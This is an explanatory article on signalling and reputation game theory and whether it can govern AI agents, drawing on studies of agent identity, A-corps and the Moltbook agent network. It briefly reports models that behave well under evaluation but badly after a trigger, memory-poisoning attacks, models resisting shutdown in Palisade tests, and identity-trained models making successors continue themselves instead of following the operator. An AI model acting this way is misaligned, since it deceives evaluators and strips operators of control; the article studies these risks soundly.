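# Signalling, reputation and other human social dynamics in interactions between AI systems

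## What are signalling and reputation games, and what do they require of the players?

People often have to decide whether to trust someone whose abilities and intentions they cannot see, and they rely on signals and reputation to do so. A signal is an observable act, such as taking a degree or offering a long warranty, from which others infer a hidden quality or intention of the actor. Reputation is what others know or believe about an actor's past conduct and use to decide how to treat that actor. Economists and biologists have modelled both mathematically, mostly since the 1970s, using game theory, the study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do.

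Researchers have begun to apply these models to AI agents. An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through tools, for example by sending messages or making payments. When many agents interact, they may thank one another, boast, keep promises or shun a cheat, much as people do. But the theory used to explain this behaviour in people assumes that players keep one identity, remember what happened, and lose something when others stop trusting them. An AI agent may not meet any of these conditions, because its operator (the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it) can copy, rename or reset it.

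### Signals that cost something

The standard starting point is the hiring problem in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer learns how productive workers are only some time after hiring them. Suppose able applicants are worth 2 to the employer and less able applicants are worth 1. Anyone can acquire any level of education, e, but it costs the less able e and the able only e/2, counting money, time and unpleasantness. In this example, education doesn't make either group more productive.

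Suppose the employer believes that everyone who reaches some education level e* is able and that nobody below it is. It pays the first group 2 and the second group 1. Education short of e* doesn't raise the wage, and education beyond e* doesn't raise it further, so each applicant chooses between no education at a wage of 1 and exactly e* at a wage of 2.

- A less able applicant would keep 2 − e*, and so stays out when e* is above 1.
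- An able applicant keeps 2 − e*/2, and so goes in when e* is below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds. At e* = 1.5, a less able applicant would be left with 0.5 after taking the degree and does better on the plain wage of 1, while an able one is left with 1.25 and so takes the degree. The employer's belief is then confirmed by how the people it hires perform. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming and treats them as the mark of an equilibrium. If the requirement is 0.8, less able applicants also gain by taking the degree (1.2 against 1), and the employer can no longer use it to distinguish the two kinds. If the requirement is 2.5, neither kind takes the degree.

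Education works as a signal only because it costs the two kinds of applicant different amounts. If it cost both e, they would respond to any wage offer in the same way, and employers could not tell them apart by their education. Stafford states the general rule in *When trusted signals collapse* that a signal stays reliable only if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest.

Signalling of this kind can be pure waste. Raising the bar from 1.1 to 1.9 costs able applicants more without sorting applicants any better. If half the applicants are able, an employer without a signal would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, less able applicants get 1 and able applicants keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so everyone would be better off without it. Able applicants can gain from the signal when they are a minority. If only one applicant in five is able, the average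 wage without the signal is 1.2, while a bar at 1.2 leaves able applicants with 1.4 after education costs.

Spence also found that requirements can persist even when they carry no information. If the employer in the same half-and-half population pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without, both kinds of applicant get the 0.4 units, because even the less able keep 1.1 after the cost of education. The employer never meets an applicant without the education, and so never gets to test the belief that such a person would be worth only 1. This can happen even when education costs everyone the same. An outsider who sees a whole community perform a laborious ritual therefore can't conclude that the ritual gives its members any information.

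Costly signals are useful between strangers. Spence's job applicants, for example, enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers rely on signalling costs instead.

### Handicaps, and honest signals that come free

Biologists met the same problem in animals. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces the history. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi tried to explain ornaments such as the peacock's plumage, which seem to lower a male's chance of survival. He argued that a peahen can rely on the display because a low-quality male could not bear the burden. He later extended this to every kind of signal as the handicap principle, which holds that a signal must burden the signaller to be reliable. Many biologists doubted it until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, honest displays evolve if each additional bit of display harms low-quality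 males more than high-quality males. This is close to Spence's condition, with reproductive success in place of wages. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and most of the field agreed.

The conclusion goes further than the model, as a toy case shows. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) describes an animal that can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then signals honestly at no cost. The cost of exaggerating deters them, and no animal incurs it as long as all are honest. Similarly, if education in Spence's example cost the able nothing and still cost the others e, any bar above 1 would separate the two groups at no cost to anyone.

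Lachmann and colleagues ask why some animals use costly signals and others do not. The size of a male sparrow's black bib correlates with his fighting ability, though a larger bib takes almost no extra resources to grow. Other sparrows can check the claim by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their ability. A peahen cannot check a mate's genetic quality when she chooses him, because it shows up only later, in their offspring. This leads to the prediction that animals will use conventional signals that take little to produce where their interests coincide or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

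When receivers do the punishing, they punish a signaller for what they *think* it claimed, so misreadings are harmful to it and precise signals have an advantage. When a signal instead relies on a display that takes many resources to produce, the signaller gains from any trick that reduces the resources needed, and over time enough such tricks could make the display useless as a signal. A signaller has no comparable control over punishment by others.

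Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalise the objection. In their model, the equilibrium cost to honest signallers can take any value, including a negative one, where the signal benefits its sender whatever the receiver does. Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. Számadó is an author of all three works, so they are not independent, but a reader can check the toy case by hand. These arguments do not imply that honest signals are usually cost-free. When a chick begs for food, the main cost may be the risk of attracting a predator, which is the same for a hungry chick and a full one. Lachmann and colleagues still expect honest begging to be costly in that situation.

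### Talk that costs nothing

Most human communication is cheap talk, which consists of messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) adds that the listener cannot verify them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that such messages can still matter. They don't directly change anyone's payoff, but listeners act on them, and the speaker cares what the listeners do.

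In their example, a firm, Rayco, is hiring Sally, who knows her own ability. Rayco wants to put her in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding one if it is low. In the first version, Sally wants this too. The demanding job is worth 2 to her if her ability is high and 0 if it is low. The undemanding job is worth 0 to her if her ability is high, because she would be bored, and 1 if it is low. She tells the truth and Rayco believes her, since a lie would put her in the job she values less. If one payoff changes, so that the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way, and Rayco would learn nothing from her claim.

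Many real cases lie in between. Sally may want to seem somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she gets a job she cannot handle. Farrell and Rabin take this case from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed in 1982 that talk can be credible here only if it is vague. Sally would exaggerate any exact claim. If Rayco distinguishes only a few broad bands of ability, claiming to be in the next band up may be a bigger exaggeration than she wants. The further the two parties' interests diverge, the broader the bands have to be.

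Even when the players' interests coincide completely, it can be rational for the listener to ignore the speaker. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, her messages may as well be meaningless, and if they are meaningless, Rayco is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this outcome babbling, and it is always an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd among people who share a language. People start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also lie less than the theory predicts.

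Repeated interaction can also make cheap talk work. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which low-cost signals evolve between parties with opposed interests and nothing to coordinate, as long as the same individuals keep meeting.

### Meeting the same partner again

The usual model of repeated dealing is the prisoner's dilemma. It is the best-known social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who meet once and care only about points both defect, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

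Now suppose that after every round another one follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. Cooperating with a partner because the same two will meet again is direct reciprocity, and its harshest form is permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other player defects, and from then on always defect. If both players follow this rule, one who keeps cooperating can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

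One who defects now gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The defector gains one point today and loses one point in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is nine at δ = 0.9 and a quarter at δ = 0.2, so on average defecting loses points in the first case and gains them in the second.

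Cooperation is possible when δ is above 1/2, but it isn't certain. If each player expects the other always to defect, both keep defecting at any δ, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. On this reasoning, cooperation also fails if the players know which round is last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

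Permanent retaliation also has the drawback that one slip ends cooperation for good. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes tit for tat, a gentler rule of copying the partner's last move, and more generous variants that forgive an occasional mistake and do even better. All of these rules require players to remember their partner's last move. This gets difficult in a large population because memory is limited, players misread one another, and there are too many partners to keep track of.

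### Being watched by third parties

Indirect reciprocity means cooperating because third parties will learn of it and treat the cooperator well. It doesn't require two members of a group to meet twice, which they may never do if the group is large. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) describes the usual model. A donor decides whether to give a receiver a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. An observer judges the donor good or bad and, in the simplest version, shares that judgment with everyone.

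Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that helping can benefit the helper in such a group only if q, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, exceeds c/b. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that the partner refuses to help others, and each member is donor once and receiver once per round. A helper then earns b − c. A lone free rider gives up nothing and still receives b from every donor who doesn't know its reputation, an average of (1 − q)b. Helping is better if b − c > (1 − q)b, that is, if q > c/b.

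If commenting on a colleague's draft takes an hour and saves the colleague four, then c/b, the hours spent divided by the hours saved, is 1/4. When colleagues know one another's records half the time, a helper gains three hours per round and a free rider gains only two. When they know them one time in ten, the free rider gains 3.6 hours, more than the helper's three, and helping dies out.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 is a version of this same game. Setting the cost at 1 and the benefit at 2, then adding one point to every result, gives those four payoffs. The ratio c/b is then 1/2, the value that δ had to reach. So the chance of being known helps sustain cooperation between strangers in the same way that the chance of meeting again does between two regular partners. Ito and Tanimoto (2020) reached a matching result in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social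 dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, where they redid an earlier calculation and found that direct and indirect reciprocity have the same payoff matrix.

A group also has to agree on what counts as bad. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm into an action rule, which prescribes how to treat others given their reputations, and an assessment rule, which determines how an act changes the actor's reputation. The assessment rule is harder to get right. If every refusal to help looks bad, a member who refuses to help a known cheat loses standing, which discourages punishing cheats. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, ran an evolutionary model of competing norms, and the most successful was one they call stern-judging. Under this norm, helping a good individual or refusing to help a bad one earns a good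 reputation, and doing the opposite earns a bad one.

Such a rule works only if members share a view of who is good. Pires points out that if they keep their opinions private and don't compare them, an observer often cannot tell whether a refusal to help was exploitation or deserved punishment. Conditional helpers and outright defectors then end up with similar reputations, so members who refuse to help the "bad" also punish conditional helpers.

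### What the players need to have

Both kinds of reciprocity need a *lasting identity*. A partner has to recognise the player who defected last time, and an observer's judgement has to stay attached to the player who earned it. An actor that can freely take a new name can escape its record. Spence's applicants don't need a lasting identity and may appear only once, but the employer has to stay in the market, and the degree has to belong to the person who shows it.

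For an AI agent, identity can also mean its configuration, which is everything that determines its behaviour: the model, instructions, tools and stored memory. An operator can change any of these and keep the account name, but the record then describes a configuration that the account no longer uses. An operator can also start a thousand instances (running copies) of the same configuration, and it is unclear whether they should share one reputation or each have their own.

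The *records* that players need differ from game to game. In direct reciprocity, each player's own memory of the partner is enough. Indirect reciprocity requires a record that third parties can read and have grounds to believe. The employer in Spence's model needs something closer to statistics, a history of how people with and without the degree turned out. Spence reserves the word "signal" for traits that applicants can alter and calls unalterable ones indices. He notes that a criminal or service record counts as an index once the events are past, which connects signalling to reputation. Applicants can still get more education, but they cannot change what they have already done, which makes an honest record valuable and gives people a reason to forge records.

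*Observers* are essential only in indirect reciprocity, where q, the probability of knowing another player's reputation, is zero without them. Conventional signals that are easy to send similarly depend on receivers who can check a claim and are willing to punish a false one.

All of the games assume that consequences matter to the player, and this is the assumption most open to doubt when the players are machines. Applicants choose education by comparing wages with costs, and players in a repeated game cooperate now because they want points in later rounds. If players don't care about these outcomes, the games' thresholds don't predict what they will do. Pires has modelled mixed populations in which humans copy successful strategies while artificial agents keep a fixed one, so losing reputation never changes what the agents do. In these mathematical models, agents that helped only those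 in good standing raised human cooperation, agents that helped everybody encouraged people to defect, and agents that never helped could wipe out cooperation. Pires says the models lack a connection to recent language models, but they do show that players that don't respond to incentives can change the incentives of everyone else.

The consequences may also affect someone other than the agent. If buyers avoid a badly rated trading agent, its operator loses money and may rewrite its instructions. Reputation can then change the agent's behaviour through the operator, even if the agent itself does not respond to ratings. The speed of that change depends on how quickly the operator notices and reacts.

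### Why a human pattern might appear among machines

When AI agents do something that looks like human social behaviour, there are three quite different reasons why they might.

On the incentive explanation, the pattern serves the agent's goals. An agent keeps its promises because it will meet the same partner again and δ is high, just as a person should by the same calculation. On the imitation explanation, the agent's language model learned the pattern from human text. People thank those who help them, so the agent writes thanks, even in exchanges that no third party will see and where nothing follows from it. On the platform explanation, the rules of the place where the agents meet cause the pattern. Suppose a forum shows the posts with the most votes first. Posts that get a few early votes are seen more and so collect more votes, and a steep ranking emerges even if every agent votes at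 random among the posts it is shown. No agent needs to care about rank for this to happen, though the result may look like a hierarchy of prestige.

The explanations come apart when an experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Explanation | Different agents | Different instructions | Different stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Little changes, if the new agents pursue the same payoff and can work out what pays | A new goal changes behaviour; new wording for the same goal does not | Behaviour follows: cooperation drops when δ or q falls below its threshold |
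| Imitation | The pattern varies with the model and the text it learned from | Wording, persona and setting matter, even with payoffs fixed | Little changes, even where the pattern has stopped paying |
| Platform | The pattern survives, even with simple scripts in place of language models | Little changes, unless the platform itself supplies the instructions | Little changes until someone alters the rule |

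Real cases will often mix the three, and some mixtures are hard to separate. Developers also train models by trial and error with rewards, and a habit rewarded in training may persist after the reward is gone, which from the outside looks just like imitation. If people lie less than the theory implies, as Farrell and Rabin observe, then a model that learned from people could be more truthful than its incentives alone would make it, at least until somebody instructs it otherwise.

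The reverse confusion is also possible, because the prisoner's dilemma is common in textbooks. A language model that cooperates at δ = 0.9 and defects at δ = 0.2 may be weighing its future payoffs or repeating what textbooks recommend. Changing the payoffs would help distinguish the two. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 3.5, the same derivation gives a critical δ of 0.6 instead of 0.5. An agent that responds to the payoffs should then switch from cooperating to defecting at δ = 0.55, while one that has only learned that long games call for cooperation has no reason to switch.

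## Do AI agents meet the conditions that reputation depends on?

A bad rating deters cheating only if the potential cheat expects it to hurt them. People usually do, because they can't easily shed their name, face and past. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that agents built on language models differ so deeply from people that reputation cannot govern them at all. Much of their case is right, but reputation both informs customers and punishes cheats, and some of their objections apply to only one of these functions.

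### The reputation loop and what breaks it

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. An actor does something, and the people around it judge the act, reward or punish it, and add their judgement to a record under the actor's name. The record affects how credible the actor seems, and so whether others trust it with more work. That work produces new behaviour to judge. For example, passengers may avoid an Uber driver with poor ratings, and Uber may remove a driver whose score falls below a certain level. The rating helps passengers predict the next ride and also costs a bad driver income.

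Hu and colleagues list eight preconditions for this loop and argue that four properties of language-model agents break them.

| Precondition | What it requires | What breaks it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party is still there when others use the rating | Replaceable parts, costless copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, costless copying |
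| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Fluid persona, replaceable parts |
| Iteration | The same parties keep interacting | Fluid persona, replaceable parts |
| Observability | Third parties see the conduct or hear of it reliably | Fluid persona, replaceable parts (what observers see no longer predicts much) |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both remember | Detachable memory, costless copying |
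| Sanction sensitivity | Losing reputation hurts the rated party | Detachable memory, costless copying |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Detachable memory, costless copying |

Not every game needs all eight. Direct reciprocity, for example, works without observers.

An operator can change an agent's model, instructions, tools or stored memory and keep its name. One name may also refer to a team of agents running different models. Agents with separate reputations may share a model, since most of the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

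Training gives a model a default character, usually a helpful assistant, but instructions can replace it and long conversations can gradually weaken it. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic, and another in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations made drift from the trained assistant character about seven times as fast. Some models also behave well under evaluation but badly after a later trigger. Their good record is then a biased sample, and more ratings of the same kind don't correct the bias.

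An AI agent's memory is detachable. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while it works, so it loses whatever happened in a session when the session ends, unless something outside the model stores it. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent, in the text it is processing, that it has been in jail. The agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but it loses the lesson once that text is gone.

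An operator can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start an identical one under a new name within seconds. Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that when participants can change names freely, a community must either distrust every newcomer or let cheats return with a clean record.

Hu and colleagues argue that these properties together produce a "credibility trap". A high score leads people to hand over riskier work, although the system now running under the same name may not be the one that earned the score. The score can also draw blame away from the operator, whom a regulator could take action against.

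### Does losing a reputation have to hurt?

Sanction sensitivity is the most disputable of the eight conditions. Hu and colleagues argue that exclusion must hurt, and that punishment doesn't deter unless it changes something inside the punished party. They cite brain-imaging research in which social exclusion activated a region that also responds to physical pain. The research helps explain why people care about reputation, but it doesn't show that only pain can make an agent care about it.

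The theory of indirect reciprocity doesn't require players to feel pain. Nowak and Sigmund's threshold, q > c/b, which Hu and colleagues cite, compares what helpers and free riders earn. In the evolutionary versions of the game, individuals don't learn. Each follows a fixed strategy, with no more feeling than a model with frozen weights, and strategies that earn less leave fewer copies.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, similarly argue that legal penalties work on any competent goal-directed system that can recognise that a penalty would obstruct its goal, even if the system has no fear and no deep attachment to its own existence. If an agent managing a warehouse loses its money, it can't buy stock. If the agent also has to pay for its own computing power, losing its money means it can't run.

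A bad rating can change behaviour in two ways. The agent may avoid cheating because it expects to lose work it needs. Or the operator may drop agents that customers avoid and run more of those they like, so that ratings affect which agents are in use even if no agent ever considers them. This selection favours whatever behaviour earns good ratings, which may include flattering customers.

The evidence on foresight is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the models' play depended on the prompt and didn't settle into stable strategies. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation where visitors can watch models respond to changing penalties, but this demonstration is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

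Even an agent that weighs consequences perfectly may gain more by cheating than by staying honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that attracts business. The value of that reputation depends on how good the ratings are and how much evidence supports them. At each point, the agent or whoever controls it can stay honest, or take part of what customers have entrusted to it and restart from a worse position. Honesty is the better choice if the lost future income and the cost of starting over add up to more than the immediate gain.

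Suppose an established agent earns $10 a day and could steal $100. It could then start again under a new name for free, but would earn nothing until that name had a record. If building a record takes thirty days, the agent would lose $300 in income by stealing, so it does better to stay honest. It would lose only $50 if rebuilding took five days, and stealing would be profitable. Easy copying weakens reputation here by making recovery faster, whether or not the agent can suffer. A better reputation also isn't always a stronger safeguard, because customers entrust more to a well-rated agent, which gives it more to steal.

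### Does stored memory restore continuity?

Operators can give an agent a memory file. RepuNet, the system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), goes further and makes each agent keep track of its own reputation. It prompts the agent with the agent's description, memory of how it performed and previous reputation. The agent then writes an updated reputation, judging itself on traits such as trustworthiness and competence. The agent's weights stay fixed, but its next decision can take account of how the last one turned out.

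Hu and colleagues reply that this works only because RepuNet's designers keep identities and configurations stable and exclude attackers, and that none of these conditions holds on the open internet. They regard an agent's external memory as a database that someone else controls. An operator can wipe it, and in one attack they cite, outsiders planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate just by sending queries.

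In a repeated game, an agent's memory can serve the same purpose whether it is stored inside the model or in a file. Tit for tat requires only a record of the partner's last move, which a text file can hold. The agent must read the file before it acts, though, and anyone else who can edit the file could tamper with it. If the agent's memory is wiped, it loses what it learned, but customers who remember its name can still avoid it, and the operator still loses those sales.

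### What does a bad rating attach to?

Hu and colleagues compare an AI agent with a person who has dissociative identity disorder, in which two or more personality states share one body. Courts have never settled whether to hold each personality responsible, treat the personalities as symptoms, or hold the body responsible for whatever it did. Philosophers similarly disagree about what to count as a mind in an AI system. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes one view that counts a persona within a single running instance as a candidate mind, and another that groups together all instances of a model that share the persona.

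The practical question for reputation is who loses when a rating falls. Suppose forty companies of equal size run purchasing agents on the same model version. One of them, Larkin, saves 500 a day by instructing its agents not to check suppliers. A Larkin instance approves a supplier that doesn't exist, and the customer leaves a bad rating. Suppose such complaints drive away a total of 4,000 a day in business from the party named in the ratings, if that party is still trading.

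The instance finished its job and shut down before the customer noticed. It will get no more work, so a rating attached to it penalises nobody. Larkin's other instances have clean records, and Larkin still saves 500 a day. A rating could matter to an instance that runs for months and has its own memory and customers.

Suppose the bad reputation attaches to the model version, so customers avoid all forty companies that use it. If the companies share the loss equally, each loses 100 a day, which leaves Larkin 400 ahead. The other thirty-nine lose 3,900 between them for something they didn't do. They have a reason to change models, and the developer, which sells to all forty, has a reason to make the next version refuse such instructions, though the weights already in use won't change. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) notes that models already get informal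 reputations from benchmarks and word of mouth, and in its economic model an agent's reputation affects what clients will pay.

Larkin, the operator, loses 4,000 a day to save 500. It has a strong reason to restore the checks, and it can reach all its instances with one new instruction.

Ratings sometimes need to track the model version rather than the operator. Suppose a model skips checks whenever its instructions are long, whichever company runs it. Each company gets a few complaints that look like bad luck, and only ratings by model version reveal the pattern.

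Arbel and colleagues use a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, to show how punishment can fail to deter. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will work. A thousand AI instances with one shared goal would resemble the twins in the second case.

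Rating the operator also limits the damage from replacing an agent's parts. If Larkin switches to a cheaper model, its old ratings become a less reliable guide to how its agents will behave, much as a restaurant's reviews do after the chef leaves. But Larkin will still lose customers if the new model is worse, so it has a reason to test the model first, unless it is about to leave the market or can easily take a new name.

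### Corporations, operators and continual learning

Corporations have no bodies and can replace every employee, yet they have reputations. Hu and colleagues answer that corporations are backed by people with bodies, since shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This is a good reason not to treat an ownerless agent like a company. But their answer also implies that a party can have a reputation without having feelings if someone who controls it bears the loss, as in Larkin's case.

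Hu and colleagues accept holding the operator accountable as a remedy for today's services, where an identifiable company runs the agent. They expect this to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the human at the top gets blamed for decisions they could neither understand nor control. In their view, it fails completely for agents without a human principal, such as those whose owners abandoned them. They think the web is moving towards such agents and point to agents on blockchains that already control their own wallets. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, but customers can stop hiring an operator without waiting for a court.

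The reply is convincing for an abandoned agent that keeps running on somebody else's server, but less so for an agent that pays for its own computing power out of its earnings. Such an agent needs customers, so a bad rating threatens it directly, although it may be able to escape the rating by taking a new name.

Models may one day keep learning after deployment, so that a bad rating has a lasting effect on them. Hu and colleagues reply that this would partly solve the memory problem but make behaviour less stable, so ratings would predict it less well. That is a fair objection if a rating is meant as a forecast. But a rating used as punishment is meant to change behaviour, and a human driver who improves after complaints also makes old ratings out of date. A rating system can handle gradual change by giving recent ratings more weight. Hu and colleagues add, more convincingly, that learning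 would not solve the problem of copying. An operator could restore a version saved before the model learned from the bad rating.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a lasting party for sanctions and reputation to attach to. In their terms, thin identity ties an AI system's act to a responsible human, while thick identity picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals, which the law can then reward or punish. They think thin identity is not enough, because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. Similarly, few people would want a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage.

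One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public register would list its owners. A managing AI would hold a cryptographic key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the A-corp's act. The manager could also issue limited permissions, such as letting one instance inspect network settings but not change them, or letting another spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the limit, and would not need to know whether it was dealing with the same AI as the day before.

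The A-corp can then keep one reputation while the models and instances running it change. Arbel and colleagues expect it to behave coherently because of what they call the resource constraint. The AI systems running an A-corp need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, whatever those are, so a manager has a strong reason to share the key only with systems whose goals match its own. In their example, one instance of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and a second is told to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research taxi prices but not spend freely. If a manager misjudges its partners, they may drain the A-corp's assets and leave it unable to do anything. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those that act coherently and respond to fines and lost business.

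This is a theoretical prediction, and the infrastructure for A-corps doesn't exist yet. Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only their stake. The owners of a thinly funded A-corp could therefore let it cheat and go bankrupt, then escape its bad reputation by registering another for a fee. To prevent this, the proposal relies on the cost of registering and funding each new A-corp, and on courts making owners pay personally when an A-corp is underfunded or a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption would be enough, partly because a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with it. They eventually want the law to require A-corps for AI agents that deal with the public.

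Hu and colleagues call the proposal a constructive complement to their own diagnosis, but object that it restructures liability without making the agent itself accountable. Restructuring liability may be enough for deterrence if the systems that control the A-corp act to protect its assets.

### What a model counts as itself

Whether an AI system treats a penalty as its own loss may depend on what it takes itself to be. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six ways to draw the boundary of an AI's self: the weights, a single instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, and a whole system including its tools and memory. According to a summary in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), Douglas and colleagues set this boundary through a model's instructions and measured its behaviour on a misalignment task and its stated preferences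 among identities. Hu and colleagues report that changing the boundary altered behaviour as much as changing the model's goals did. The models' descriptions of themselves also shifted with the interviewer's expectations.

A model's attachment to an identity doesn't show that the identity makes sense. A follow-up experiment, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, gave models self-contradictory identities in their instructions and then offered them coherent ones. Some models consistently preferred the contradictory identity, and even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the preference in weaker forms.

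Hao and Ho used training instead of instructions. They took five open-weight models and trained five versions of each on 1,200 questions and answers about what the model is. The answers said, for instance, that the model is its weights and ends when no copy of them remains, but they expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then asked the models to make choices in hypothetical situations, such as a proposal to delete the current deployment and give its work to a substitute.

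| Trained to identify with | Says an identical deployment "is me" | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Single instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

If these choices carried over into action, deleting one misbehaving instance would be a weak threat to a model that identifies with its weights, as long as an identical copy remained. A penalty that followed the weights might be a stronger threat. The reverse would hold for a model that identifies with a single instance. However, Hao and Ho didn't test ratings or penalties, their models only chose among written options, and they trained each version only once.

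It isn't clear where models draw the boundary between themselves and others by default. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more when told that the machine held their only copy, and take this as a sign that some models extend concern to their copies. In Hao and Ho's study, models without identity training almost never recognised a copy as themselves, and they accepted replacement by a copy less often than by a stranger. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, which may explain the different results.

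Training a model to identify with something that outlasts the instance could give it a reason to protect a shared reputation, but Hao and Ho's results suggest it could also make the model less likely to set up successors that follow the operator. When asked to set up a more capable successor, models without identity training made the successor follow the operator in 96% of responses. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46%, and in most of the remaining responses they made the successor a continuation of themselves.

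## Does a social network made up of AI agents behave like a human one?

Moltbook is a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, whose accounts belong to AI agents. It opened in late January 2026 and made headlines within days because its agents seemed to be founding a religion and debating their own consciousness. Meta later bought it. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts, reply to comments, vote, and follow other accounts. This activity is public, so researchers can study a large population of agents with the methods they already use on human networks.

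### How an agent takes part

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and carries out tasks without being asked each time. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how it connects to Moltbook. The operator installs a file of instructions from the site, including one to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a list of chores. Each time it wakes, the agent downloads the current checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. It reads the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops. The interval was several hours at first and half an hour from 5 February. Agents earn nothing by taking part.

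The company that runs the site therefore writes part of every agent's instructions. An agent that comments on a stranger's post may do so only because the checklist includes a step for it.

It is also unclear who is behind the accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that researchers at the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have, an average of 88 each, and anyone with an agent's access key could post under its name.

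Most of the 1.5 million agents never posted or commented. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October and found about 185,000 agents that had ever done either. Together they wrote 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number of active agents peaked at nearly 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. Most other studies cover only the first days or weeks, when activity was unusually high.

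### Patterns that Moltbook shares with human networks

On Moltbook, as on human sites, a few accounts write most of the content and most write little. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed the site's first three and a half days and found that activity per agent roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.70. On that fit, a fifth of the agents with at least 10 posts and comments have at least 100, and a fifth of those have at least 1,000. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because extreme values are rare but much more common than in, for example, human height.

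De Marzo and colleagues found heavy tails in the number of comments per post and in the number of posts and subscribers per submolt. During the launch, comments per post closely followed a power law, but over eight months a lognormal, which is also heavy-tailed, fitted better.

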